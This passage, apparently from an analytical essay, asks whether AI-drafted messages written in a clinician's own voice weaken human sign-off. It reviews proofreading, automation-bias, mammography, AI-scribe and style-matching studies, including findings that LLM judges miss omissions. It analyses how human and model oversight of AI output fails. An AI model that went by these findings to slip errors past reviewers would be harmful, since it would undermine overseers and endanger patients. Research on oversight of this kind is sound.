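|---|---|---|---|
| Own | No | 90.4% | 80.4% |
| Someone else's | No | 88.8% | 82.4% |
| Own | Yes | 84.8% | 81.2% |
| Someone else's | Yes | 88.8% | 88.8% |

Without studying, people found about 85% of the errors overall and did equally well with their own essays and a stranger's. With studying, they found about 83% of the errors in their own essay and 89% in someone else's. Burgoyne had predicted this pattern, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). Studying also helped people with others' essays at least as much as it hurt them with their own.

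Burgoyne combined all four comparisons from the two experiments and found that people were 0.11 standard deviations worse at proofreading their own writing than someone else's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.58 worse to 0.35 better. The interval is wide enough to include a moderate handicap, so the experiments don't show that writers proofread their own work equally well. But they make it hard to believe that writers are nearly blind to errors in their own text. Reliably detecting an effect as small as 0.11 would take about 4,300 people.

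Burgoyne worried that the task was artificial, since people rarely proofread an essay after hearing that someone has added mistakes to it. The closest real situation Burgoyne could suggest was an author reviewing a copy editor's changes. But the added mistakes make the experiments more relevant to AI drafting, because an overseer also checks text that is supposed to be their own for mistakes that someone or something else made.

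### How familiarity could hide an error or expose it

There are two main explanations of what familiarity does to a proofreader, and they make opposite predictions.

Daneman and Stainton favored the expectation account, in which a reader who knows what is coming looks at a word here and there, fills in the rest from memory, and "sees" the word that ought to be there. Burgoyne's eye-tracking data provide some support. Students who had studied their own essay spent 163 seconds proofreading it and fixed their eyes on it 707 times, compared with 197 seconds and 857 times for students who had studied someone else's. Burgoyne found no such difference among students who hadn't studied the essay.

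There is better evidence that people miss more errors in predictable words, whoever wrote them. In *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, Harris and Perfetti (2016) gave students a 14-page biography of Al Gore containing 40 misspelled words. They wrote versions of each sentence that made the misspelled word easy or hard to guess. For example, "systim" was easier to guess after "solar" than after "cosmos". In the main experiment, 71 students caught about 86% of the misspellings when the word was hard to guess and about 80% when it was easy. Two further experiments showed the same tendency less consistently.

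Even a generic draft is probably quite predictable, because language models write by choosing likely words, and a familiar style doesn't help an overseer predict a lab value. Voice match could still weaken review of the overseer's stock phrases, which are easy for that overseer to guess. A physician who ends every message with "let me know if it isn't better by Friday" may not notice that the draft has "Monday" instead.

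The salience account predicts that someone who knows a text well should more easily notice anything foreign in it. Pilotti and Chodorow (2012), in *Does familiarity with text breed complacency or vigilance?*, found evidence against this. According to Harris and Perfetti, participants in that experiment were less likely to detect an error as familiarity increased. But they had studied whole essays and then proofread isolated sentences from them, which may be why the result differs from Levy's.

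The same two researchers had earlier found support for the salience account in an experiment on collaborative writing, where writers often find other people's mistakes in their own text. This experiment resembles AI drafting more than the other proofreading experiments do. Participants looked for errors in a passage they had written and in one by someone else. In both, a computer program had replaced small grammatical words with other real words, which a spell-checker wouldn't flag. People were better at finding and correcting these errors in their own passage. On the salience account, a writer who remembers writing "of" notices that they didn't write "or". The results also suggested that a substantial change of typeface could make writers less likely to notice such errors, because their text would look less familiar.

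The two accounts can both be right. Readers who know what a word should be may skip it and miss an error, but if they do look at it, they may notice the error faster. The effect of familiarity would then depend on how carefully they were already reading. That would explain why experiments with slightly different tasks keep producing different results, although a small effect and small samples could also explain this.

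### A familiar voice in an unfamiliar text

Both accounts assume the reader remembers the text. In one, the reader fills in the word they remember, and in the other, they notice that the word on the page is different. An overseer reading a new draft in their own style knows how they would phrase things but has no memory of the text.

Research on rereading suggests that familiar words alone don't reliably make a text easier to read. *Reading Fluency* reports seven experiments on whether reading one text makes a different one easier to read. It did when the second text continued the theme of the first, whether or not they shared vocabulary. When two unrelated stories shared vocabulary, people read the second one more slowly. In *Fluent and Nonfluent Forms of Transfer in Reading*, good readers benefited from having already read a passage intact, but seeing its words in scrambled order didn't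 reliably help them. The scrambled words did help poorer readers.

A voice-matched draft resembles the overseer's old messages much more in vocabulary and rhythm than in content. If these findings carry over, the style alone frees little or no attention, and knowing the patient is what makes a message easy to follow. The physician knows the patient equally well whatever the draft's style. However, neither paper tested the effect of a lifetime's exposure to one's own writing, which could make reading easier even though a few hundred shared words don't.

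A bigger problem for the salience account is that a language model writes the true and false sentences of a draft in the same way. In the collaborative-writing experiment, the errors came from a different source than the text around them, because the program had replaced words the participants chose. If a model imitates the physician well, a false statement such as "no results have come back yet" sounds as much like the physician as the greeting does. A familiar style can therefore make a clumsy phrase stand out, but not a false statement written in that style.

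A supporter could reply that overseers will notice claims they wouldn't make themselves, even in familiar phrasing. For example, a physician who never recommends an x-ray for a certain kind of elbow pain would be surprised to read that recommendation in a message that otherwise sounds like them. This seems right, but the physician would presumably notice it in a generic draft too, because they are relying on knowledge of their own practice. Perhaps a familiar voice still helps, because when every sentence of a draft is slightly off, people may get used to it and stop reacting. None of the proofreading experiments tested this, since none used an imitation of the reader's style.

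### Wrong words and wrong facts

Almost all of the planted errors in these experiments were misspellings or wrong words. Mouthaan and Vitello (2022), in *What impacts success in proofreading?*, a literature review for Cambridge University Press & Assessment, distinguish these from errors of meaning, which require a reader to remember, interpret and connect earlier parts of the text. Mouthaan and Vitello also describe the research on how features of a text affect proofreading as very small and limited.

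The mistake in the physician's message, in the sentence about test results, is even harder to catch than this suggests. The sentence is grammatical, correctly spelled, and consistent with the rest of the message. It conflicts only with a result that arrived in the patient's chart that morning, so reading the 59 words more carefully helps the physician find the mistake only if it leads them to open the chart.

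The expectations that hide factual errors also differ from those that hide typos. A proofreader misses "systim" because they expect "system". The physician misses the sentence about results because they know the patient had none yesterday and expect that to still be true. So a false statement may be most dangerous when the overseer already believes it, regardless of whose style it is in.

Omissions are even harder to catch because there is nothing on the page to look at. Harris and Perfetti included 10 missing words and 10 repeated words along with the misspellings. They also varied the instructions. In one experiment they asked students both to find errors and to understand the text, in another they gave priority to finding errors, and in the last they presented the task as a comprehension test and said only that they would appreciate students circling any errors they noticed.

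| Instructions | Misspellings found | Repeated words found | Missing words found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find errors and understand the text | 83% | 48% | 52% |
| Give priority to finding errors | 84% | 54% | 57% |
| Understand the text | 71% | 31% | 34% |

Even students who knew that words were missing, and had practised finding them, overlooked nearly half. A missing word leaves a broken sentence, but a draft that omits a warning to call if the elbow swells may have nothing wrong with any of its sentences. The lack of evidence on this kind of omission is serious, because the medical drafting models that Seegmiller and colleagues tested mostly erred by leaving out things an expert clinician would have said.

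Familiarity might help an overseer catch some omissions. An overseer who always ends messages with the same warning could notice when the AI leaves it out. But that benefit comes from the message's usual structure, which a checklist or standard template would provide without imitating the overseer's word choice or rhythm.

The table also shows that error detection depends heavily on whether people are looking for errors. Students who were reading for comprehension found only about a third of the missing words, and this figure excludes 14 students who circled nothing. In Daneman and Stainton's experiment, everyone knew that there were errors to find. An overseer approving routine messages is somewhere in between, because their task is to check, but most drafts are fine and nobody has told them there is an error. A benefit of familiarity found in people who are looking for errors may not hold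 for people who aren't.

Finally, proofreading tests only some of the ways a review can go wrong. Someone who has seen a misspelling has little left to decide. The students in Harris and Perfetti's main experiment wrongly marked, on average, fewer than three correctly spelled words each over 14 pages. Misses in such a task therefore mostly reflect poor detection (a low d′, in signal detection terms). An overseer signing off on AI output also has to decide whether to object to claims that are merely doubtful. A familiar voice could leave the overseer's ability to spot errors unchanged and still make them more reluctant to object, as Trouche and colleagues' participants were when they judged arguments they took to be their own.

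### Whether the time saved goes to the facts

A more practical argument, which doesn't depend on this psychology, is that an overseer who doesn't have to fix a draft's tone can spend that time checking its substance.

Suppose a hypothetical physician has an hour to review 40 messages, or 90 seconds for each. If rewording a generic draft takes 50 seconds, 40 seconds remain for reading it and checking the chart. If the draft already sounds like the physician, nearly all 90 seconds remain. Looking up the latest results might take 30 seconds, which would leave only 10 seconds to read the generic draft but nearly a minute to read the other.

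This view is plausible partly because people often reword text without checking its content. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed changed the wording of suggestions but usually kept the idea. If most editing is like that, an overseer loses little by skipping it.

But some editing does make people read closely. The physician who cut 103 words to 59 had to decide what the patient needed to hear, and it's hard to decide that about a sentence without considering whether it is true. The participants in Baumler and colleagues' study were asked to work on the style of the drafts, and they corrected facts in about 31% of them. They might have corrected more if the style had needed no work, or they might have noticed the factual problems only because they were already going through every sentence.

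It is also doubtful that people use the time they save to check more carefully. In the experiments by Levy and colleagues, readers read faster as they grew familiar with a passage, and they found just as many errors. That would be a good outcome for sign-off, but it only supports the claim that review stays intact. Burgoyne's students who had studied their own essays finished 17% sooner than those who had studied someone else's and, if anything, found fewer errors. A physician with 30 messages still waiting would probably spend an extra 50 seconds on the next message.

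To test the practical argument, an experiment would need to give overseers the same drafts in a generic style and in their own, with false statements and omissions planted in both versions. The overseers shouldn't know about the errors, and they should be free to consult the source material and stop whenever they like. If the argument is right, overseers with the matched drafts will spend more time on the source material and miss fewer errors, without objecting to more of the sound drafts. If they finish sooner and miss just as many errors, the matched voice is a harmless convenience, but if they miss more, the view is wrong.

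The experiment should also include drafts in a short, plain style that isn't the overseer's but that they would be happy to send. The practical argument requires only that the draft need no rewording, which a good house style might also achieve. If overseers checked those drafts as well as they checked drafts in their own voice, the time saved would be a reason to write better drafts rather than to imitate the overseer.

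## The view that automation does the damage, whatever the voice

On the third view, the physician would probably have missed the error about test results even in the tool's ordinary prose. In the experiment closest to this situation, physicians missed two-thirds of the errors in AI drafts that had not been tuned to sound like them. If they missed those errors because they were relying on software, a familiar voice can't make their review much worse.

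Good evidence shows that people check automated work badly. The conclusion that voice therefore adds little to the problem is less well supported, because none of the studies behind this view compared one overseer's voice with another.

### Why people stop checking automated work

Automation bias can lead people to act on wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. A physician, for example, may take the absence of an alert to mean that no new results have arrived. Checking takes effort, and people can easily skip it when a plausible answer is already on the screen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names a preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of the bias.

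Automation can weaken review even when its output isn't fluent text. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in medicine, mentions a study of software that interprets electrocardiograms. When the software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, this led to unnecessary treatment with rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

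Complacency develops when a system is usually right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what seemed to be a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the product's credibility. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. A wrong suggestion reduced the share of correct grades from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Since every radiologist started with the ten correct suggestions, we can't tell how much those suggestions contributed to the drop.

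People can become complacent without being lazy. Suppose an overseer wants to minimise the total cost of their mistakes, and a missed error is *k* times as bad as a false alarm. If a share *p* of the drafts are faulty, signal detection theory puts the best threshold at

c = ln[(1 − p) / (k × p)] / d′.

A hypothetical reviewer with a d′ of 2 who considers misses and false alarms equally bad should miss 16% of faulty drafts if half of all drafts are faulty. If only one draft in a hundred is faulty, the same reviewer should miss 90% of the faulty ones, because almost every suspicion would be a false alarm. Even if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold still gives a miss rate of 42%. So as a tool improves, a sensible overseer will approve a larger share of its remaining errors, although fewer errors in total. The formula assumes that the reviewer keeps reading every draft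 equally well, so one who starts skimming will do worse.

Anchoring is the tendency for a starting point to pull people's final answers toward it, even when they adjust. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) tested this with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, once alone and once with AI support. The support made them more accurate overall, but in 7% of cases, wrong AI advice led them to abandon an estimate they had got right on their own. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it did make the experts anchor more strongly on the AI's number.

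Anchoring on a draft can lead an editor to miss what the draft leaves out. Someone editing a draft message to a patient can stop once every sentence is acceptable, without asking what the patient needs to know, as they would have to if they wrote the message from scratch.

Forming a judgment before seeing the AI's advice may not help much. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which radiologists followed wrong AI advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before reading the scan. When they read the scan first, they still revised a correct impression toward the wrong advice in 33.9% of cases.

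### Physicians who sent faulty messages

The experiment closest to the 59-word message example is a simulation Biro and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They asked 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area to review AI drafts of replies to 18 patient messages, edit them as needed, and "send" them. Four drafts contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled a medication's name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth responded to a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, with generic advice about stomach viruses.

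For each of the four errors, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to make an adequate correction, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* gives the average miss rate as 66.6%. Only one physician addressed all four.

Between 35 and 45% of the physicians, or seven to nine people, sent each faulty draft unchanged. For each error, at least four more edited the draft but didn't fix the problem, though some may have tried. Having to edit a draft therefore doesn't guarantee that an overseer will catch what is wrong with it, which makes it less worrying that a good voice match would save people the editing.

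Afterwards, 95% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use, and 70% that they were accurate. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. That seems plausible in daily practice but less convincing for this experiment. The physicians had little time to become complacent over 18 drafts, and errors weren't rare, since four of the drafts were faulty. They may have already trusted such drafts before the experiment began.

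A bigger problem is that every message came with a draft, so the experiment doesn't show what the same physicians would have written unaided. Some may not have known the current vaccination guidance, and a physician can mistake ketoacidosis for a stomach bug even without a draft. Others may have noticed the misspelled medication and decided that the patient would understand. The 66.6% is therefore a good measure of how many errors get past this kind of review, but not of how many do so because of automation bias.

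In practice, clinicians also ignore most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found from software logs that 75 healthcare professionals at a large health system in New York City used only 19.4% of the drafts. A simulation that asks people to review every draft therefore probably exaggerates how many of a tool's errors reach patients.

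### Missed cancers, with no prose involved

A study of mammograms provides the comparison that the message experiment lacks, and writing style can't explain its result. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 cases twice while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. They worked alone the first time, and six weeks later they used a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool had failed to mark and 14 scans without cancer on which it had marked something.

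On the 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six. With the AI, their eyes also settled on fewer points per second in these cases (0.44 instead of 0.47). In *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), the researchers attribute the missed cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses" when the AI failed to highlight the right area.

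The readers' individual looks also became shorter, falling from 0.56 seconds to 0.54, but accounts differ on which cases this happened in. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, which covers the full paper published in *Radiology* in July 2026, reports it for the missed cancers. Taib and colleagues' own abstract reports it for the scans that the AI had wrongly marked, as does Hall.

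This is direct evidence that an AI's output can make people search less carefully even when it contains no text and so can't imitate anyone's writing. But the changes in eye movements were tiny, and a 6% drop in the rate of looking doesn't seem enough to explain why readers found little more than half as many cancers.

The results for scans without cancer suggest that a higher threshold for raising the alarm was also responsible. A reader who followed the tool's marks would have raised more false alarms on the 14 scans it had wrongly marked. Instead, the share of these scans that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. So readers flagged less with the AI, whether or not there was a cancer. Putting both sets of medians into the formulas for signal detection gives a rough estimate of the changes. Readers seem to have become much more reluctant to object (c rose by about 0.7) and somewhat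 worse at telling cancers from harmless features (d′ fell by about 0.3). Both values of d′ are below zero because the researchers picked cases the AI had got wrong, and people get many of these wrong too.

One possible reason is that the tool scores each mark out of 100, and a low score can be reassuring. On one normal scan, the AI scored its marks at only 10 to 35. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the patient when they worked alone, but two did when they used the AI.

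All the readers read the cases without AI first, so some of the change could come from seeing the scans a second time. But their eye movements changed only on cases where the AI was wrong, and rereading wouldn't explain that. The experiment was also unlike ordinary screening because the AI was wrong on a large share of cases, and most of the readers had little experience with such tools.

Other studies of mammography are mixed. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, radiologists with AI support detected 7% fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms, and their average reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13. That again looks like less effort and a higher threshold. But in an earlier article by Hall (2025), AI made no difference to detection, false alarms or reading time when 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, and the radiologists looked longer at the areas with lesions. The results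 are compatible, because a tool that is usually right can direct attention to the right places on average and still do a lot of harm in the cases it misses.

If the AI's 59-word message leaves out a new result, the omission is like a missing mark on a mammogram. That omission alone could keep the physician from opening the chart, whatever the message's style.

### Drafts that decide the content

Mammogram readers give a verdict on an image, but an overseer editing a draft also starts from its content. An early experiment shows how much of that content overseers keep. In *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2023) asked six oncologists to answer 26 invented messages from cancer patients, and later to edit GPT-4's draft replies to 26 others, changing whatever they liked.

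The replies the oncologists wrote alone averaged 34 words, compared with 169 for GPT-4's drafts and 160 for the edited versions. In the kinds of content they covered, the edited replies showed no detectable overall difference from the drafts but differed clearly from the replies the oncologists wrote alone. The oncologists more often gave long explanations and advice on self-care when they had a draft, and were less likely to tell patients to come in or say what they themselves would do next.

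The drafts also made the oncologists' replies more alike. When two oncologists answered the same message, the researchers compared the topics they covered using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.10 without drafts and 0.52 with them. This is hard to explain unless the drafts determined much of what patients heard.

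Some of the extra content was probably good for patients, since busy oncologists rarely have time to explain so much. The oncologists also judged that 12 of the 156 drafts could cause severe harm or death if sent unedited, and they edited drafts more heavily when they considered them more harmful. But it is easier for an oncologist to notice a dangerous sentence than to notice that a draft leaves out advice they would normally have given, such as telling the patient to come in.

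The lengths are perhaps the best evidence for the third view. A 169-word draft doesn't sound like an oncologist who writes 34 words, yet the oncologists cut only about nine words on average. If an unfamiliar voice were much of a safeguard, they would probably have rewritten more.

Another result suggests that voice matters, or at least that beliefs about the author do. The researchers hadn't told the oncologists where the drafts came from, and in 31% of cases the oncologists thought a person had written them. They edited these drafts less than the ones they attributed to AI. They may have trusted a human author more, but a better draft would also seem more human and need less editing.

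AI drafts don't always make the final document worse. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), three readers wrote reports on 20 chest scans, with and without simulated AI drafts. Half of the drafts contained one to three deliberate errors. With drafts, the median time per report fell from 573 to 435 seconds, and the finished reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors, compared with 0.38 without. The difference in errors could easily be due to chance.

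This is encouraging but weak evidence. Three readers are too few to rule out a substantial increase in errors on the faulty drafts, and several of the researchers worked for a company that develops AI for radiology. When readers had no AI draft, they started from a standard template describing a normal scan, which could anchor them too. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the AI drafts, so readers knew which sentences to compare with the images. A message to a patient usually has no such highlighting.

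### Which errors get through

The harm from poor review depends on how often drafts are wrong and whether overseers tend to miss the kinds of error that drafts contain. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports a trial at the University of California, Davis, of an AI scribe, which listens to an appointment and drafts the physician's note. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians used it for 7,545 notes and assessed the quality of 356 drafts.

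They found that 18% of these drafts left out something the physician would have included, 11.5% contained something the AI had made up, and 9.3% misused something people had really said. One draft recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Nineteen drafts, or 5.3%, had an error that the physician considered a serious risk if nobody corrected it, such as a wrong instruction to continue the current dose of the diabetes drug metformin.

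The vendor had data on editing for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) exactly as the AI had written them. The trial didn't check whether any of these notes contained errors. If serious errors were as common in them as in the assessed drafts, seven or eight of the 143 would contain one. The real number may be lower, because physicians are more likely to leave a good draft alone. It could also be higher, because the physicians counted only errors they noticed, and they were looking for errors when they counted.

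Other audits have also found that AI scribes mostly err by leaving things out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. The paper's own audit of three commercial scribes found at least one verified failure in 31% of 565 notes, and two of the products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations.

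Readers of an argument tend to overlook missing steps. In an online experiment reported in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed each of 800 people one moral scenario with a picture, along with an AI's verdict and its step-by-step reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and in the rest the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction, or inserted an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and the d′ values in the table are calculated from their answers.

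| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | |
| Step missing | 39.4% | 0.7 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 |

Some participants may have thought the missing step was too obvious to state, in which case they didn't miss an error. Even so, the difference is large. People also reported fewer errors when they agreed with the AI's verdict, much as Trouche and colleagues would expect.

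In Biro and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, as Fox and colleagues point out. Between 13 and 15 physicians missed each error, so the rates could differ only slightly. Medical training may help physicians notice omissions, since a physician who recognises ketoacidosis knows what the reply should have said. But the simulation included only four errors, too few to compare types with any confidence.

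Using a second model as the overseer doesn't solve the problem. Fox and colleagues gave models the transcript of an appointment and had them separately score two versions of a note, one complete and one flawed. Across eight ways of asking, the models scored the flawed note lower 79 to 94% of the time when it contained something added or altered, but only 50 to 63% of the time when it was missing something. Guessing would give 50%. It helped to have the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still detected only 37% of the notes with omissions.

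Omissions are common, which partly weakens the case that voice matters. A missing warning has no style, so it can't sound right or wrong to the overseer. A familiar voice could lead the overseer to miss it only by making them think less about the message as a whole.

### How much damage is left for voice to do

Supporters of the first view can accept nearly all of this evidence. If physicians miss two-thirds of errors in generic drafts, they still catch a third, and a familiar voice might reduce that. The effect could matter even when the miss rate is already high. Suppose that a familiar voice raised an overseer's threshold for objecting by 0.3 on the scale of c. An overseer who missed 20% of errors would then miss about 29%, and one who missed 67% would miss about 77%. The increases are about the same size, but the second matters more because that overseer caught few errors to begin with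 and would now catch 30% fewer.

Evidence that automation lowers scrutiny even without prose does not rule out an effect of prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the possibility that fluent, assured language makes automation bias worse, but says that none of the studies it reviewed had tested this directly.

In a related experiment, Park and colleagues varied how confident the AI's reasoning sounded, using words such as "might" in some versions and "definitely" in others. Participants, who always knew the reasoning came from an AI, reported an error 50.4% of the time when the wording was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral, and 40.5% when it was confident. So wording can affect how readily people object to a text even when they know an AI produced it.

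Those percentages seem to include the sound reasoning, since the average for the flawed reasoning alone would be nearer 58%. Part of the drop may therefore be fewer false alarms, and confident wording may have made people more reluctant to object without making them worse at spotting errors. Confidence also differs from familiarity, because the word "definitely" indicates how likely a claim is to be true, while a physician's usual greeting doesn't. Still, participants' stated trust in the AI didn't change with its tone, so asking overseers whether they trust a drafting tool, as Biro and colleagues did, might not reveal that its style was affecting them.

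The third view also depends on the drafts in these studies sounding unfamiliar to their reviewers. The oncologists' drafts almost certainly did, given their length. But nobody measured how closely the drafts in the physician simulation matched each physician's own writing, and Baumler and colleagues' participants felt well represented by texts that remained mostly in a model's style. If some physicians already felt that the generic drafts sounded like them, the effect predicted by the first view may explain part of their high miss rate.

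The third view could be right that voice doesn't make reviewers less careful but wrong that it makes little practical difference. Clinicians in the New York study used about a fifth of the drafts. If drafts in their own voice led them to use three-fifths, and they checked each draft as well as before, about three times as many of the tool's errors would reach patients.

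## Do people accept more, and check less, when a draft sounds like them?

Under both of the first two views, clinicians would use more of a tool's drafts if the drafts sounded like their own writing. The views differ on whether clinicians would also check those drafts less well, so evidence that people accept more wouldn't show which view is right.

Researchers have measured acceptance in a few experiments with personalized writing tools. No experiment appears to have planted errors in drafts and varied whether they matched the reviewer's voice. Most of the indirect evidence comes from people who were writing text rather than approving it.

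### Style matching in an experiment with 176 writers

In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) had 176 university-educated people from the US, the UK and Canada write three texts of at least 200 words each: an email offering a partnership between two software companies, a proposal for a product feature, and a cover letter. They wrote the email alone. For the other two, they could press a button to get one suggested sentence from GPT-4o, which they could accept, reword or ignore. For the cover letter, the software presented the model as Emma, a coach for style and tone.

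Half of the participants, chosen at random, first submitted a sample of their own writing. GPT-4o summarised the sample's style in five points, and the software attached this summary to each of their requests. The table shows how their results differed from those of the other half, averaged over all three texts. Felt authorship is the average of the ratings for ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection.

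| Outcome | Effect of style matching | p |
|---|---|---|
| Felt authorship (1 to 7) | +0.43 | 0.001 |
| AI text in the final draft | +5 percentage points | 0.04 |
| Edits per text | −8 | 0.89 |
| Mental workload (1 to 7) | +0.05 | 0.64 |
| Rated quality (1 to 7) | −0.01 | 0.86 |
| Time per text | −345 seconds | 0.29 |

AI help lowered people's sense of authorship by about a point compared with the email, and style matching restored some of it. Most of the gain came from the cover letters, where it was 0.86 points. The gain in the proposals was 0.34 points, which could easily be chance.

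The five-percentage-point rise in AI text is an average that includes the email, which contained no AI text in either group. In the two texts where people had help, the share of AI text in the final draft must have risen by about seven points, from roughly 26% to 33%.

Both of these results are probably less certain than their p-values suggest. Each person wrote three texts, which are less informative than three texts by different people. Zhang and colleagues say they allowed for this, but their reported standard errors are the size one would get by treating all 528 texts as independent. With a proper correction, the rise in felt authorship would probably remain statistically significant, but the rise in AI text might not.

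The request for a writing sample could also explain the gain in felt authorship. Only people in the style-matching group had to provide one, so they had reason to think that the tool had learned from them. That belief might have made the result feel more like theirs even if the suggestions had sounded no different.

Zhang and colleagues count it as a benefit that acceptance and ownership rose together. They worry that AI help leaves people feeling detached from texts they are responsible for. If people had accepted more AI text but felt less ownership, they would have seemed to be handing the work over to the machine. Since both rose, the researchers think people experienced the matched sentences as an extension of what they wanted to express. They also point out that people with AI help, matched or not, made far fewer edits than people writing alone but didn't finish reliably sooner. They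 think this is consistent with people shifting effort from wording to content, much as in the second view.

The same results could look worse to someone who depends on the writer to catch the tool's mistakes. More of the final text came from the tool, people felt more strongly that it was theirs, and there is no sign that they put more work into it. If people are less critical of reasoning they take to be their own, as Trouche and colleagues found, then a stronger feeling of authorship could lead them to check the text less carefully. But responsibility was one of the four ratings, and a person who feels more responsible for a text might check it more carefully.

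The experiment doesn't settle who is right, because participants had almost no facts to check. The companies and the job were invented, and the researchers planted no errors. Raters judged sentence structure, vocabulary, coherence and argument, but not accuracy, and participants could earn up to $10 extra for writing that scored well. The other rows of the table don't show that people checked just as much, either. For example, the estimate for time is compatible with a change of between about 16 minutes less and 5 minutes more per text.

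Without style matching, the model sometimes added superlatives and more confidence than the writer's own sentences supported. The researchers thought these additions seemed to come from someone else, yet writers accepted some of them. This is a small clue that an unfamiliar voice may make an exaggeration stand out without getting people to remove it.

Style matching could also be conspicuous. One participant had submitted a short story about gardening as a writing sample, and got a cover letter that compared a software tool to "breaths of fresh air revitalizing weary landscapes". People write differently on different occasions, so a tool that learns from the wrong sample may attract more attention than one with a generic style.

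Zhang and colleagues propose a button that rephrases a suggestion in the user's voice, for people who like an idea but not its wording. Some of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed did this rephrasing by hand.

### Professional writers who feared they would accept more

Hwang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *It was 80% me, 20% AI*, found no rise in acceptance. Nineteen professional writers, in genres from poetry to science writing, each wrote two passages of about 200 words with suggestions from GPT-4. For one passage, the model had a sample of the writer's work to imitate. The order was random, and the writers didn't learn how the two conditions differed until they had finished both passages.

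On average, the share of suggestions that writers accepted differed by about 2 percentage points between the versions (p = 0.79), and they asked for suggestions about equally often (p = 0.90). But with so few writers, the true difference in acceptance could be more than 10 points in either direction, so this result doesn't contradict the modest rise in the larger experiment. The two experiments also measured different things. A writer can accept the same share of suggestions and still end up with more AI text.

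The writers may also have behaved the same way with personalized and generic AI help because the imitation of their voices was too faint to matter. Hwang and colleagues asked 30 keen readers to compare AI-assisted passages by six of the writers with something the same writer had written alone. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how well a passage preserved the writer's voice, the personalized passages averaged 3.30 and the generic ones 3.37.

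Two writers accepted far more of the personalized suggestions than the generic ones. One took 67% compared with 41%, and the other 71% compared with 20%. Since the average barely moved, some of the others must have accepted less. Some people may be much more susceptible to a familiar voice than others, but each of these percentages comes from a single short passage, so they are weak evidence.

The writers' own impressions differed from the averages. Most preferred the personalized version once they knew which it was, and some worried that it would lead them to accept more of its suggestions. Many believed they had contributed much more with the generic version because they kept having to revise its suggestions. The more experienced writers were particularly concerned about novices, who may not yet have a voice of their own.

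According to one remark in their interviews, writers more often felt they had to switch into a supervising role with the generic version, while working with the personalized version felt more like an exchange between partners. This is what one would expect on the first view. However, the writers were supervising the text to keep its style consistent, and a supporter of the second view would say that an overseer can safely do without that kind of supervision.

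Most of the writers also considered a text authentically theirs as long as they decided what went into it, no matter who wrote the words. If overseers feel the same way, approving drafts could itself give them a sense of authorship. A physician who has approved hundreds of a tool's messages might come to regard its usual phrases as their own, even if the tool never tried to imitate the physician's writing.

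### Personalized content is not a personalized voice

A third experiment, reported in *AI Personalization Paradox* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger change in behaviour. Its tool adapted to what people had marked while reading and did not match their style, so the result is not evidence about voice.

Each of the 46 participants read two newspaper articles on opposite sides of a question, such as whether social media is good for society, and could highlight whatever seemed important. They then wrote an essay of 350 to 500 words with suggestions from GPT-4.1. The model drew only on the participant's highlighted passages for 24 of them, and on the full articles for the other 22. Participants knew which version they had.

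| | Highlighted passages only | Full articles |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested passages accepted | 49% | 31% |
| Unchanged AI text in the essay | 92% | 71% |
| Edits | 588 | 1,847 |
| Length of essay in words | 415 | 515 |
| Felt authorship (1 to 7) | 3.7 | 4.8 |

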